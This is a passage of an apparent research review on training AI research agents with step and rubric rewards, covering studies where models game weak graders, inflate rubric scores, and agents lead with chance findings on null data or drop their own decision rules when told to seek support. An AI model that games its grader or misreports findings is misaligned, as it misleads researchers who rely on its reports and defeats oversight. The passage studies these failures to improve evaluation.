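In *SciencePRM*, a solo student project for a Stanford course, Ma (2026) asked whether it helps to reward an agent specifically for sound scientific method. The agent analysed gene activity data, and six rules scored its method. One rule checked whether the agent had corrected for running many statistical tests. It looked for specific statistical routines, so the agent couldn't earn credit just by writing "adjust".

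By the end of training, agents rewarded under these rules completed 33% of 24 test tasks, compared with 21% for agents rewarded only for generic behavior, such as running code without errors and using the data, and 39% for agents rewarded for right answers. Ma then replaced the rules with a grader trained to judge method. The success rate rose from 15% to 53% after 20 training steps, then fell to 36% after 60.

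Ma attributes the fall to the agent learning to score well with the grader rather than do the task well. That is plausible, since the peak came at the same point in all three runs. But agents trained on right answers also finished at 39%, well below their best result of 56%, so some of the fall may come from noise in such a small test or from unstable training.

A separate benchmark judges how well an agent carries out the whole analysis. Agents trained with the learned grader met 52% of its criteria, while agents trained on right answers alone met 25%. The first group scored much higher on method without getting better results, which could mean that they had learned rituals, or that they worked more soundly in ways the original tasks didn't measure.

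Another of Ma's runs casts doubt on both readings. Its grader was broken and gave no usable score 98% of the time, so the agents got almost no reward for their steps. They still met 43% of the criteria, though this varied widely between runs. Step rewards may therefore explain much less of the gap between 52% and 25% than they seem to.

The working grader gave unsound steps about 0.7 to 0.8 on average, compared with about 0.95 for sound ones, so an agent still earned most of the credit for an unsound step. The difference was still useful for choosing between finished attempts. When the grader picked the best of eight, success rose from 18% to 46%.

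### Habit or strategy?

Gigerenzer asked whether researchers follow the null ritual because they believe in it or because they are playing a game to get published. In an agent, the closest equivalent to belief would be a trained habit, such as adding a power calculation to every report, whoever reads it, because training made that likely. An agent would come closest to playing a game if it worked out what the grader rewards and did that.

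The model that answered every problem with one empty sentence picked up the habit by trial and error during training, because of a weakness in the grader. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model knew it had a grader. Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories adopted poor methods in much the same way, through selection, without anyone planning it. But such a small model is a poor guide to what more capable agents know about how people grade them.

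A developer could test for the difference by changing what an agent believes about its grader while keeping the task the same. She could tell it that the grader gives no credit for looking for confounds. If the agent stops looking, it was probably doing so for the grader, because the search is just as useful as before. She could also give it a dataset someone else has already collected and say that the grader ignores sample-size calculations. If it still calculates how many people to recruit, that looks like habit, much as when many of Loftus's authors insisted on keeping their p values.

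Even a clear result would leave some doubt, since training could produce a habit triggered by cues. An agent might add robustness checks whenever it sees the word "rubric" without working out anything about the grader. Its written reasoning won't necessarily settle the matter. Uesato and colleagues caution that such reasoning need not represent how a model reached its answer, and an agent that writes "reviewers will expect a power calculation" may have copied the phrase from a paper.

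The difference matters most when developers try to fix the problem. If an agent calculates sample sizes out of habit, they can train it on examples in which the result determines whether the study goes ahead. An agent that does the calculation to satisfy its grader may learn to handle those examples well, then go back to copying the customary effect size whenever it expects nobody to check.

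## What happened when language models were trained on lists of criteria?

Developers can usually check answers in mathematics, and often in data analysis. Many questions in medicine and science have no single answer to check, so developers have begun to train models on rubrics instead. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed what this did to a model's answers. The researchers, who work at the data company Scale AI, trained the model with GRPO, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each question had its own rubric, and the score was

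reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight.

Suppose a rubric about pregnancy gives 5 points for explaining why the blood becomes more dilute, 3 for advising the reader to see a doctor, and 2 for not recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that explains the dilution and recommends no unsafe drug, but doesn't advise seeing a doctor, earns (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

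### Weak and strong graders

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions, using a weak grader and a strong one separately in each field. They checked the graders against a panel of three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in training. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, matched the panel's majority on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on 92% in both fields but costs much more to run.

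Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three panel models rejected. If the grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel models reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rise in medicine with the weak grader was similar for versions of the model two and four times as large. The largest had only 32 billion parameters, so these results may not carry over to the most capable models.

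The rate of false credits can rise without the model earning more of them. If 100 new credits include 39 false ones, the rate is 39%. If the model later earns only 21 genuine credits but still earns 39 false ones, the rate rises to 65%. Some false credits may also be noise, because a grader can reject a criterion at one checkpoint and accept it at the next.

In medicine, the panel's score for the model trained with the weak grader rose from 0.25 to about 0.38, then slipped to 0.36, while the weak grader's own score kept climbing. The same thing happened on HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by doctors, where the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 0.316. So training with the weak grader improved the model at first, but after that it mostly just raised the scores that grader gave.

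Mahmoud and colleagues used other models to sort 53,447 false credits by the mistake behind them. In 36% of cases, the grader had accepted part of a criterion as the whole, such as two examples where the criterion required three. In 35%, it had treated something missing as present, such as the required reason for a recommendation. A reviewer makes the same mistake when a journal asks authors to justify their sample size and she accepts a paper that only states it. In the other 29%, the grader had accepted something related but less precise. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions, though the models that sorted the mistakes may have made the two graders look more alike than they were.

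### A better grader with the same list

The result most like what happened with reporting checklists came from the medical model trained with the strong grader. The researchers compared its answers to 500 questions with those of the untrained model. The panel models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric (about 86% leaving out ties), but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it (about 82% leaving out ties).

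The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 7, that the judges gave without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The overall rating fell more with the weak grader than with the strong one, dropping by more than two points in medicine. With the strong grader in science, it fell by only about 0.3 points, but the trained model still won just 37.6% of comparisons.

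The instructions for judging without a rubric probably made the medical result look worse. Judges were instructed to count false claims and to score an answer that listed many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the untrained model's. On the factual correctness scale, an answer with one or two errors scored 5, and one with three or four scored 3. If 5% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error and an answer with 60 contains three, so the longer answer would score two points lower even though its claims are just as reliable.

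As training went on, answers that included more of what the rubric asked for tended to contain more incorrect claims, though not a higher proportion of them. A patient who might act on any of those claims is still worse off with three errors than with one, but a doctor who can spot the errors might prefer the fuller answer. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel's marks on individual criteria matched those of human experts reasonably well, but nobody asked doctors which whole answers they preferred.

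### Why are omissions easier to list than errors?

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics' criteria caused the trouble. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical questions. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which reward it for avoiding errors or other undesirable content, accounted for 8.6%.

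Someone who knows a subject can list ten facts a good answer should mention, but she can't list every false or misleading thing an answer might say. She could add one criterion that the answer contain no false statements. To mark it, the grader would have to check every claim, whereas it can confirm that an answer mentions a fact by finding a single sentence. The criterion would also deduct the same credit for ten errors as for one, so it wouldn't discourage the model from making more errors after the first.

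Suppose a rubric has 18 presence criteria and 2 absence criteria, all weighted equally. A short, accurate answer that meets 5 presence criteria and both absence criteria scores 7/20, or 0.35. A longer answer that meets 8 presence criteria but has errors that fail both absence criteria scores 0.40. Even a perfect grader would give the longer answer the higher score. Journal editors face a similar imbalance, since a missing flow diagram is much easier to spot than a switched outcome.

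During training, the share of presence criteria that the medical model met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 52% to 50%. The largest rise, from 26% to 60%, was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor. Yet the judges working without the rubric rated the answers slightly less safe. Adding a warning because answers usually contain one is close to a ritual, but the averages don't show how often the model added one where it wasn't needed.

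Many of these criteria also take little knowledge to meet for anyone who can see the list, as authors filling in a reporting checklist always can. When the researchers gave the untrained model the medical criteria as instructions, the panel scored its answers at 0.75. Without those instructions, the model trained with the weak grader reached about half that score at best.

The evidence that the imbalance made the answers worse is correlational, so the cause may be something else. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an experiment that changes the weights, but they did not run it. If a model trained with half the weight on absence criteria wrote shorter and more accurate answers, the case would be much stronger. They also trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

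### A bias planted in the grader

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a cause experimentally by changing what the grader rewarded, not the content of the rubric. In their training environment, CHERRL, an ordinary grader scores each answer, and a second grader adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and statements praising the answer itself. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions, rewarding one feature at a time.

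In six of the eight settings, the total score kept climbing while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and format in the medical one. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a bonus raised that score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The other two features that the models picked up in the medical task did less harm, and those models scored slightly higher than the untrained one.

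The more a feature went along with good answers, the sooner it took hold. In the medical task, blessings took hold after 68 steps and the favoured words after 91, while self-praise took 460. Early in training, blessings and the favoured words were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, but self-praise was more common in bad ones. The three features that took hold in the instruction task did so in the same order. Wang and colleagues suggest that training rewards a feature along with the good work it accompanies. If that is right, the research steps most likely to become rituals are those that careful researchers already take. Six runs are too few to establish this, but it fits the causal form of Goodhart's law, in which a sign of care stops being one after people start to reward it.

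A bonus of 0.5 is large, given that the researchers counted an answer as successful if its ordinary score was above 0.5. They got similar patterns with other bonus sizes, from 0.3 to 1. The experiment shows that a biased grader can be enough to spoil training, but not how often real graders have biases this strong.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether other models could detect from the training records when the exploitation began. Monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six cases, while an agent that compared early answers with late ones found all six. A blessing at the end of one answer looks harmless and becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer has one.

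### Rewriting the justification

People can exploit a model's grading without training anything. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to answer a 15-question checklist and justify each answer. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) offered authors an assistant built on GPT-4 that read the paper, the answers and the justifications, then suggested improvements and scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. Only the authors saw the results, so a high score couldn't help them get a paper accepted.

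Authors made 234 submissions to the assistant. Of the 78 who answered a survey afterwards, more than 70% found it useful, and 35 described specific changes they would make. The most common complaints were inaccuracy and excessive strictness. Since the authors had volunteered and only a minority replied, these figures probably overstate the assistant's usefulness.

In 40 cases, authors submitted a paper twice, and their justifications tended to be much longer the second time. Some of the longer ones may have added information that readers needed. But authors can lengthen a justification without improving the paper it describes, as many did when they filled in the *PLOS ONE* checklist.

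Goldberg and colleagues then tested what a dishonest author could do. Rewriting the justifications with AI help made the assistant significantly more lenient, and fabricated justifications could raise the scores. Fabrication is fraud rather than ritual, but a grader that credits an invented account of a step is also unlikely to detect that an honest author carried out a step without thinking.

### Experts' verdict on research plans

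The most encouraging evidence for training on criteria comes from research planning. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract a research goal and ten criteria from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers. They then trained Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, to write plans for reaching the goals. A copy of the model from before this training graded the plans against the criteria, which the model writing the plans could not see.

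The grader gave a plan credit for a criterion only if the plan addressed it and the relevant part broke none of seven guidelines. Among other things, these required that part to be specific, give good reasons, have no overlooked flaws and avoid needless cost. Plans longer than 750 words lost one point, which was the maximum score.

The researchers recruited 25 experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare the trained model's plans with the untrained model's for 100 new goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal before seeing the criteria, and each had 45 minutes per judgement. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgements. Its plans had an average rating of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's. All three experts agreed on 33 goals, and they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 of them.

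The experts chose the trained model's plan 72.5% of the time for soundness, which included checking for confounders and competing explanations. This is evidence that rewarding criteria doesn't mainly produce empty steps. But they chose its plan only 43.7% of the time for clarity and 36.4% for feasibility, which they judged partly by whether a plan contained unnecessary steps. Training seems to have added some steps that the experts valued and others that they thought pointless.

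Goel and colleagues also stopped training early. After about 120 steps, the training grader's score kept rising, but the score from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer kept pace. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the training grader to score them too highly. The experts judged a model from step 100, so we don't know how they would have rated the later plans. Claude's scores are weak evidence of this, because when asked which of two plans was better overall, Claude agreed with the majority of experts only 50% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.

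In an experiment on a smaller model, Goel and colleagues removed the seven guidelines and rewarded plans just for addressing each criterion. When Claude graded the plans by the full standard, this model satisfied 19.8% of criteria, compared with 29.7% for the model trained with the guidelines and 12.0% before training. This test favours the model trained with the guidelines, because Claude graded by them too. But when language models compared the plans without using the criteria, they still chose those from the model trained with the guidelines 69% of the time. They judged its plans less feasible, however, so the stricter grading did not prevent unnecessary complexity.

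Several differences could explain why this training went better than the medical training at Scale AI. Goel and colleagues limited the length of the plans, looked for flaws in each part, and stopped training when a second grader disagreed with the first. Mahmoud and colleagues let answers get longer and evaluated a model from the end of training. Goel and colleagues also used people for the final evaluation, while Mahmoud and colleagues used models. An experiment that changed one of these at a time could show which mattered.

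Both groups judged only what a model wrote. A plan to check for confounders may look sound to an expert, but she can't tell from the plan whether an agent would carry out the check properly or what it would do if it found a confounder.

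## Do research agents already perform steps without their function?

Experts can approve an agent's research plan without knowing whether the agent would carry it out properly. To find out, researchers have to let agents do the analysis, and it helps if the data contain no real effects. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 randomised trials of an imaginary programme meant to help people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme affected none of them, so any significant difference was due to chance.

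The researchers asked four agents, two built on OpenAI models and two on Anthropic models, for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. The agents could compare outcomes, dates and groups of participants as they liked, but they had to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory it was. Depending on the agent, between 54% and 98% of the reports led with a significant result.

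An analyst who ran a single test, chosen beforehand, would get a significant result 5% of the time. With k independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 54% for 15 tests and 98% for 76. By their own count, the agents typically ran more than 76 tests, about 90 for GPT-6-Luna and more than 300 for each of the others, though many of the tests overlapped. With over 300 tests, an agent willing to lead with any significant result would nearly always have one to report. Claude Opus 5.5, the agent at 54%, therefore probably passed over significant results quite often.

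The tests themselves were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran programs that Luna had written for similar trials on fresh data with no effect, the programs gave significant results 4% to 6% of the time, as they should. Checking only the final program would not have revealed the problem, which was how the agent had chosen that analysis from among many. The problem wasn't limited to simulated data. The team also made 102 datasets from three published economics studies by shuffling the treatment or inventing one, and Luna led with a significant result in 97% of them.

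### Corrections that did not change the finding

Researchers who run many tests can use a multiplicity correction to adjust for the number of tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p value by that number. The Holm correction does the same to the smallest p value but is less strict with the rest. Most of the agents applied a correction without being asked. The table covers the reports that led with a significant result.

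| Agent | Led with a significant result | Applied a correction | Opening admitted that the finding fails | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 58% | 1% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 100% | 18% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 100% | 65% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 96% | 54% | 35% |

Sol corrected all of its significant findings, but 70% of those reports opened without giving any concrete reason to doubt the result. A correction is meant to keep people from believing a chance finding. If an agent calculates one but leaves it deep in the report and leads with the finding anyway, it has performed the step without acting on the correction.

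This criticism fits the two Claude agents less well. In more than half of their reports that led with a significant result, they said in the opening that the finding failed, for example because it did not survive a correction. Luna led with a significant result and gave no concrete reason for doubt in the opening in 83% of all its reports, compared with 62% for Sol, 23% for Sonnet and 19% for Opus. These figures better indicate how often a hurried reader would be misled than the range from 54% to 98% does.

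The instructions also explain part of the behavior. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that no agent returned the corrected p value as its main result. But the team had told the agents to save a program that reran only the chosen analysis and reported its p value, so an agent that followed the instructions would have left out the correction. The team had also asked for a finding, so an agent that offered its best candidate with a clear warning arguably did what the team wanted.

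Even a correction at the top of the report would not have guaranteed control of false positives. A Bonferroni correction works if the analyst fixes the family of tests before seeing the data and includes every analysis she might have reported. Suppose an agent looks over 18 independent outcomes, picks the one with the largest difference, tests it in three nearly identical ways, and multiplies the p value by three. If there are no real effects, it will still report a significant finding about 26% of the time, because it corrected for the three tests it ran instead of the 18 outcomes it chose from.

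Gunsilius and colleagues found the same problem when they gave agents the data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study, which compared employment at fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, where the minimum wage had risen, and Pennsylvania, where it had not. Sol chose an analysis with a p value of 0.027, counted 26 analyses that it had tried, and corrected the value to 0.70, so the result was no longer statistically significant. But when the researchers gave it random subsets of the restaurants, the number of tests it counted ranged from 6 to 194, and in at least a quarter of runs it chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. Across all the runs, it reported 129 different analyses. The original list of 26 was therefore too short for the correction to be valid.

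Corrections of this kind can also discard real effects. In 49 simulated trials where the programme did raise employment, Sol reported the same analysis each time. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of the trials and made no correction in the other nine. It kept 30 of the 49 findings. Some it discarded had p values similar to those of findings it kept in runs where it happened not to correct. Gunsilius and colleagues instead compared each p value with those from 51 trials with no effect in which Sol had chosen the same analysis, and this correction kept 39 findings. For real data, where nobody can simulate such trials, they propose rerunning the agent on parts of the data.

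Agents can also write a safeguard into their notes and then ignore it. In an analysis of whether immigration erodes support for welfare, Luna noted after its first regression that it was running the other regressions only for breadth and was not using the results to choose its model. It then chose its main outcome because "it has the clearest negative estimate".

Another model asked to review the method would probably have missed all this. Sol reviewed nearly 3,000 of Luna's analyses of the minimum-wage data for major errors, and Opus audited its verdicts. They could see the statistical model, the hypothesis and the final code, but not the search that came before. Together they passed 99.5% of the analyses, so a grader given the same material would have rewarded nearly every run. Yet the p values in Luna's reports bunched just below 0.05, the pattern economists look for when they suspect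 p-hacking in published papers.

### A decision rule that the conclusion ignored

Preregistration is meant to prevent this kind of search, and coding agents readily write detailed plans. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5), to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier project, 73 teams of human researchers had tested the same hypothesis on the same survey data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Each agent ran the whole analysis 20 times, from written plan to conclusion.

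Claude Code appeared more thorough than people. It proposed repeating the analysis with one country left out at a time in 90% of its plans, and comparing different sources of immigration figures in all of them. None of the human plans mentioned either check. It ran an average of 53 statistical models per attempt, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. About half of its plans included an explicit decision rule, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six outcomes showed a significant negative effect.

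The researchers then repeated the exercise with an added instruction to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that "most closely align" with the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, ordinary prompt | Claude Code, told to seek support | Codex, ordinary prompt | Codex, told to seek support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
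| Average share of estimates that were significantly negative | 19% | 26% | 23% | 25% |
| Plans with an explicit decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code's verdicts reversed, though its estimates barely changed. The number of its conclusions citing a rule stated in advance fell from 10 to 2. Codex changed its verdict in so few runs that chance could explain the difference. Neither agent's estimates or verdicts changed detectably under a milder prompt, which only told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies.

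Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to Claude Code leaving the decision rule out of its plans, but that can't be the whole explanation. Twelve plans had no rule under the new instruction, so even if all twelve of those runs declared support for the hypothesis, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have done so too. Only two conclusions cited a rule, so at least four runs declared support without citing the rule they had written. Some of them may have met their rule, and in others the rule may have been loose. Still, this closely resembles what the human authors did who earned a preregistration badge and then departed from their plans without saying so. A cautious verdict doesn't seem to require a rule either, since Codex wrote none under the ordinary prompt and seldom declared support.

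Claude Code was obeying an instruction, and a human assistant might have done the same. Alizadeh and colleagues warn against calling this deception, and they note that nobody has given human researchers a comparable instruction on this task. Elsewhere they describe the instruction differently, as a request to audit an earlier study that found no effect, which makes it harder to know what the agent was responding to. Whatever the agent's motives, a grader who compared the regressions from the two conditions would have seen very little difference, and one who counted robustness checks would have been impressed by both.

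### Evidence gathered and not used

Agents could easily have learned bad habits in statistics from the null ritual. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined agents in eight other domains, mostly chemistry and materials science. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one of these, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and precipitates, and each wasted experiment used up some of a limited sample.

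The researchers ran three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, more than 25,000 times in total. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label a sample of traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did, by marking each relevant step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment and linking the steps that depended on each other. On 25 traces that people also labelled, its labels agreed with theirs 96% of the time, slightly more often than the people agreed among themselves.

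In 68% of the traces, the agent gathered a result but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief because of contradicting evidence in 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%. Young would have made the same mistake in his rat experiments if he had painted the doors, seen the rats find the food anyway, and simply written that he had controlled for appearance.

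An agent that runs a test and ignores the result is performing an almost pure ritual. But these percentages count traces in which a pattern occurred, so 68% doesn't mean that agents ignored 68% of their evidence. The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's beliefs. If contradictory evidence turned up in only 40 of every 100 traces, revising beliefs in 26 of them would be a respectable record.

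Agents also ignored evidence most often on the tasks they did best, those with a known procedure, where it happened in 82% of traces. On the hypothesis-testing tasks, where they struggled, it happened in 60%. So much of the ignored evidence probably didn't matter, such as a tool's confirmation that a file had loaded. An agent may also use a result without writing that it did. The untested hypotheses are more worrying because they were more common, at 63%, on the tasks whose purpose was to test them.

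The models were also far from the newest when the study appeared in April 2026. Nobody has published the same coding for the agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested, so we don't know how much has improved.

### The case for judging how agents reason

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude, against much of the argument about ritual, that evaluating agents by their answers alone hides these failures and that developers should make reasoning itself a target of training. An agent that ignores a contradictory flame test and names the right ion by luck gets full marks on a benchmark, so a chemist who then relies on it for an unfamiliar sample has no warning that it reasons badly.

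They are right that the process matters, and it matters more in research than on a benchmark because a research question has no answer key. They also have some evidence that easier remedies won't work. Changing the scaffold, the software that prompts a model and passes it the results of its tools, made little difference to performance. On the hypothesis-testing tasks, giving an agent the first steps of a successful attempt didn't help, and its results improved only when it received nearly the whole solution.

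But outcomes were more informative than the paper suggests. In the two chemical identification domains, the chance that an agent would solve a task on every one of four to six attempts was below 5%. Someone who repeated each task several times and checked only the answers would have found that the agents were unreliable, though not why.

Measuring reasoning is also safer than rewarding it. In this study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recorded an update when it found words in the trace to support that label. An agent rewarded for updates could learn to propose a hypothesis it had no reason to believe, report a test that refuted it, and say it had changed its mind. The coding is informative partly because, as far as anyone knows, nobody has yet trained an agent to score well on it. A developer who wants to reward the use of evidence would do better to remove some of the evidence and check whether the agent's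 conclusion changes.

Experts in the field can also judge an agent's work by more than its form. Suppose researchers have answered a question in an unpublished paper, and a developer gives an agent the same question and asks them to review its work. If the agent completed all the engineering but the researchers still rejected its conclusions, that would fit the pattern of agents that handle procedures well but struggle with their purpose. But researchers who have spent months on a question may be hard on anyone who approaches it differently. Work can also deserve rejection without containing any rituals, for instance because the experiment answers a question that nobody needed to ask.

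### Different prompts and different models

Gunsilius and colleagues found that the same agent could search for significant results in one task but not in another. When they gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the minimum-wage data and asked it to lead with the "most statistically compelling finding", it declined in 97% of runs, often explaining that picking the smallest p value would overstate the evidence. It chose the same analysis in about 90% of runs, whether or not the subset of restaurants made that analysis look good. But it led with a false finding 74% of the time when given the imaginary employment programme and a milder-sounding request.

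Sonnet mentioned Card and Krueger in 19% of its sessions, so the researchers wondered whether it had behaved well because it recognised the data. They disguised the data and got nearly the same result. Luna declined the same minimum-wage request in 3 of 3,000 runs. Sol never declined, and it was about twice as likely to choose its original analysis when that analysis looked at least as significant in a subset as in the full data.

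Findings about one generation of models may also not hold for the next. An earlier study by Miao, Pritchard and Zou found that agents assigned a view for or against immigration tended to produce results that matched it. Gunsilius and colleagues got the same result with Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported that immigration significantly reduces support for welfare. With Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, no agent on either side reported a significant result that matched its assigned view. Anyone using that test to check Luna for bias would have been reassured, even though Luna led with a false finding in 97 of 99 reports.

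This inconsistency makes it difficult to tell habit from strategy. Luna ignored the views it was told to hold but responded strongly to a request for something compelling, which looks as if it was working out what the user wanted. The corrections look more like habit, because the request didn't mention them and Sol calculated them even when it didn't use the answer in the opening of its report. A more direct test would give these agents the same task and change only what they believe about who will grade it, but nobody has done this yet.

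### Did rewards for steps cause this?

Agents already produce corrections, decision rules and test results that don't affect their conclusions. None of these studies can show that rewarding steps taught agents to do this, because all of them tested finished models and none compared models that differed only in their training.

In the simulated trials, the agents were under pressure from a team that wanted a compelling finding, much as journal editors wanted significant results, and they searched until they had one. This only partly supports the argument about ritual, because a defender of step rewards could blame the demand for a finding, as she could with the history of psychology. It is harder to blame that demand for the corrections the agents calculated but didn't use, since an agent trying only to produce a compelling finding would have had no reason to calculate them.

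Imitation could explain the corrections, since a model can learn from published papers to add one without learning which analyses it should cover. Training on answers alone could also produce agents that ignore evidence, because a model that guesses correctly gets the same reward whether or not it reasons. Ríos-García and colleagues didn't test this explanation or the one about step rewards.

The experiments with rubrics compared models before and after training, and some of those models learned to satisfy the grader without improving their answers. But the models wrote answers and plans, and none had to analyse data and draw conclusions from it. A researcher could test that case by training one copy of an open model on scores for its steps and another on checked answers, then giving both copies and the original the trials in which the programme had no effect. If the copy trained on steps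 applied more corrections than the others but still had as many false main findings, that would be direct evidence that rewarding the steps had taught it a ritual.

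## Which checks on method are hard to satisfy by ritual?

Developers can alter an AI agent's data, restart it with the same instructions and see whether its conclusion changes. We can usually only guess whether a different result would have changed a human researcher's conclusion, because nobody can make her forget her data and analyse a different set.

### Does the evidence matter to the conclusion?

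Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested agents this way on 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark that gives an agent data on gene activity in single cells. They made three altered copies of the data for each question. The first only shuffled the rows and renamed the labels. The second removed the evidence for the correct answer, for instance by deleting a gene. The third reversed the evidence, so that the data supported a different option. For each question, they had chosen in advance a statistic that determined which option the data supported, and they recalculated it on every copy to confirm that the edit had worked.

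One benchmark question was which gene researchers had used to identify endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer was PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the gene was missing but chose it anyway, as "the only option left", and received full marks. Zhang and Li also swapped the values of PECAM1 with those of PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, and Opus still answered PECAM1 in all three runs.

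The table covers all 18 questions. Evidence-grounded accuracy counts a correct answer only if the agent also changed or questioned it after the withdrawal and switched to the newly supported option after the reversal.

| Agent | Accuracy | Accuracy with no data at all | Credit after withdrawal | Followed the reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
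| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the Claude agents still received 77% of the benchmark's credit after Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence. The agents' accuracy was 95%, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%.

The agents had some reason to keep their original answers. PECAM1 is the right answer to the question about the hamstring tendon, whatever the file contains, and a biologist who saw PAX7 apparently marking blood vessels would suspect that somebody had mixed up the labels. But Zhang and Li point out that most runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. When they replaced the gene names with codes on ten of the questions, the Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from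 87% to 27%, and the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could read the data but had often relied on what they already knew. The 41% figure may therefore overstate how often they would ignore evidence on a question that nobody has answered, where they have less prior knowledge to rely on.

Graders that read the agents' work were no better than the benchmark at detecting runs that ignored the data. Zhang and Li gave two language models the original answer key and a shortened record of each run. A run that followed the reversed data had only about a 10% to 12% chance of outscoring one that ignored it. When the instructions said that matching the key was not enough and the agent's own analysis had to support its answer, the chance rose to 83% with one grader and 73% with the other.

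This check is hard to pass by habit because no single response works on every copy. An agent that always keeps its answer fails when the evidence changes, and one that always calls the data insufficient fails on the original. But an agent might learn to spot the edits instead of weighing the evidence. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file, so Zhang and Li now pass every copy, including the original, through the same program. In some genetics problems, they scrambled the data so that the signal vanished but nothing was visibly missing, and the Claude agents never pointed this out. Training on reversals could also teach an agent to believe every file it receives, which would be a problem in a laboratory where people sometimes mislabel columns.

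This check mostly takes human work, because Zhang and Li built and verified each altered copy by hand. Only 22 of the 193 questions in that part of BAISBench could be answered with one statistic, and for four of those the original data did not support the benchmark's answer.

### Would the agent have chosen the same analysis on other data?

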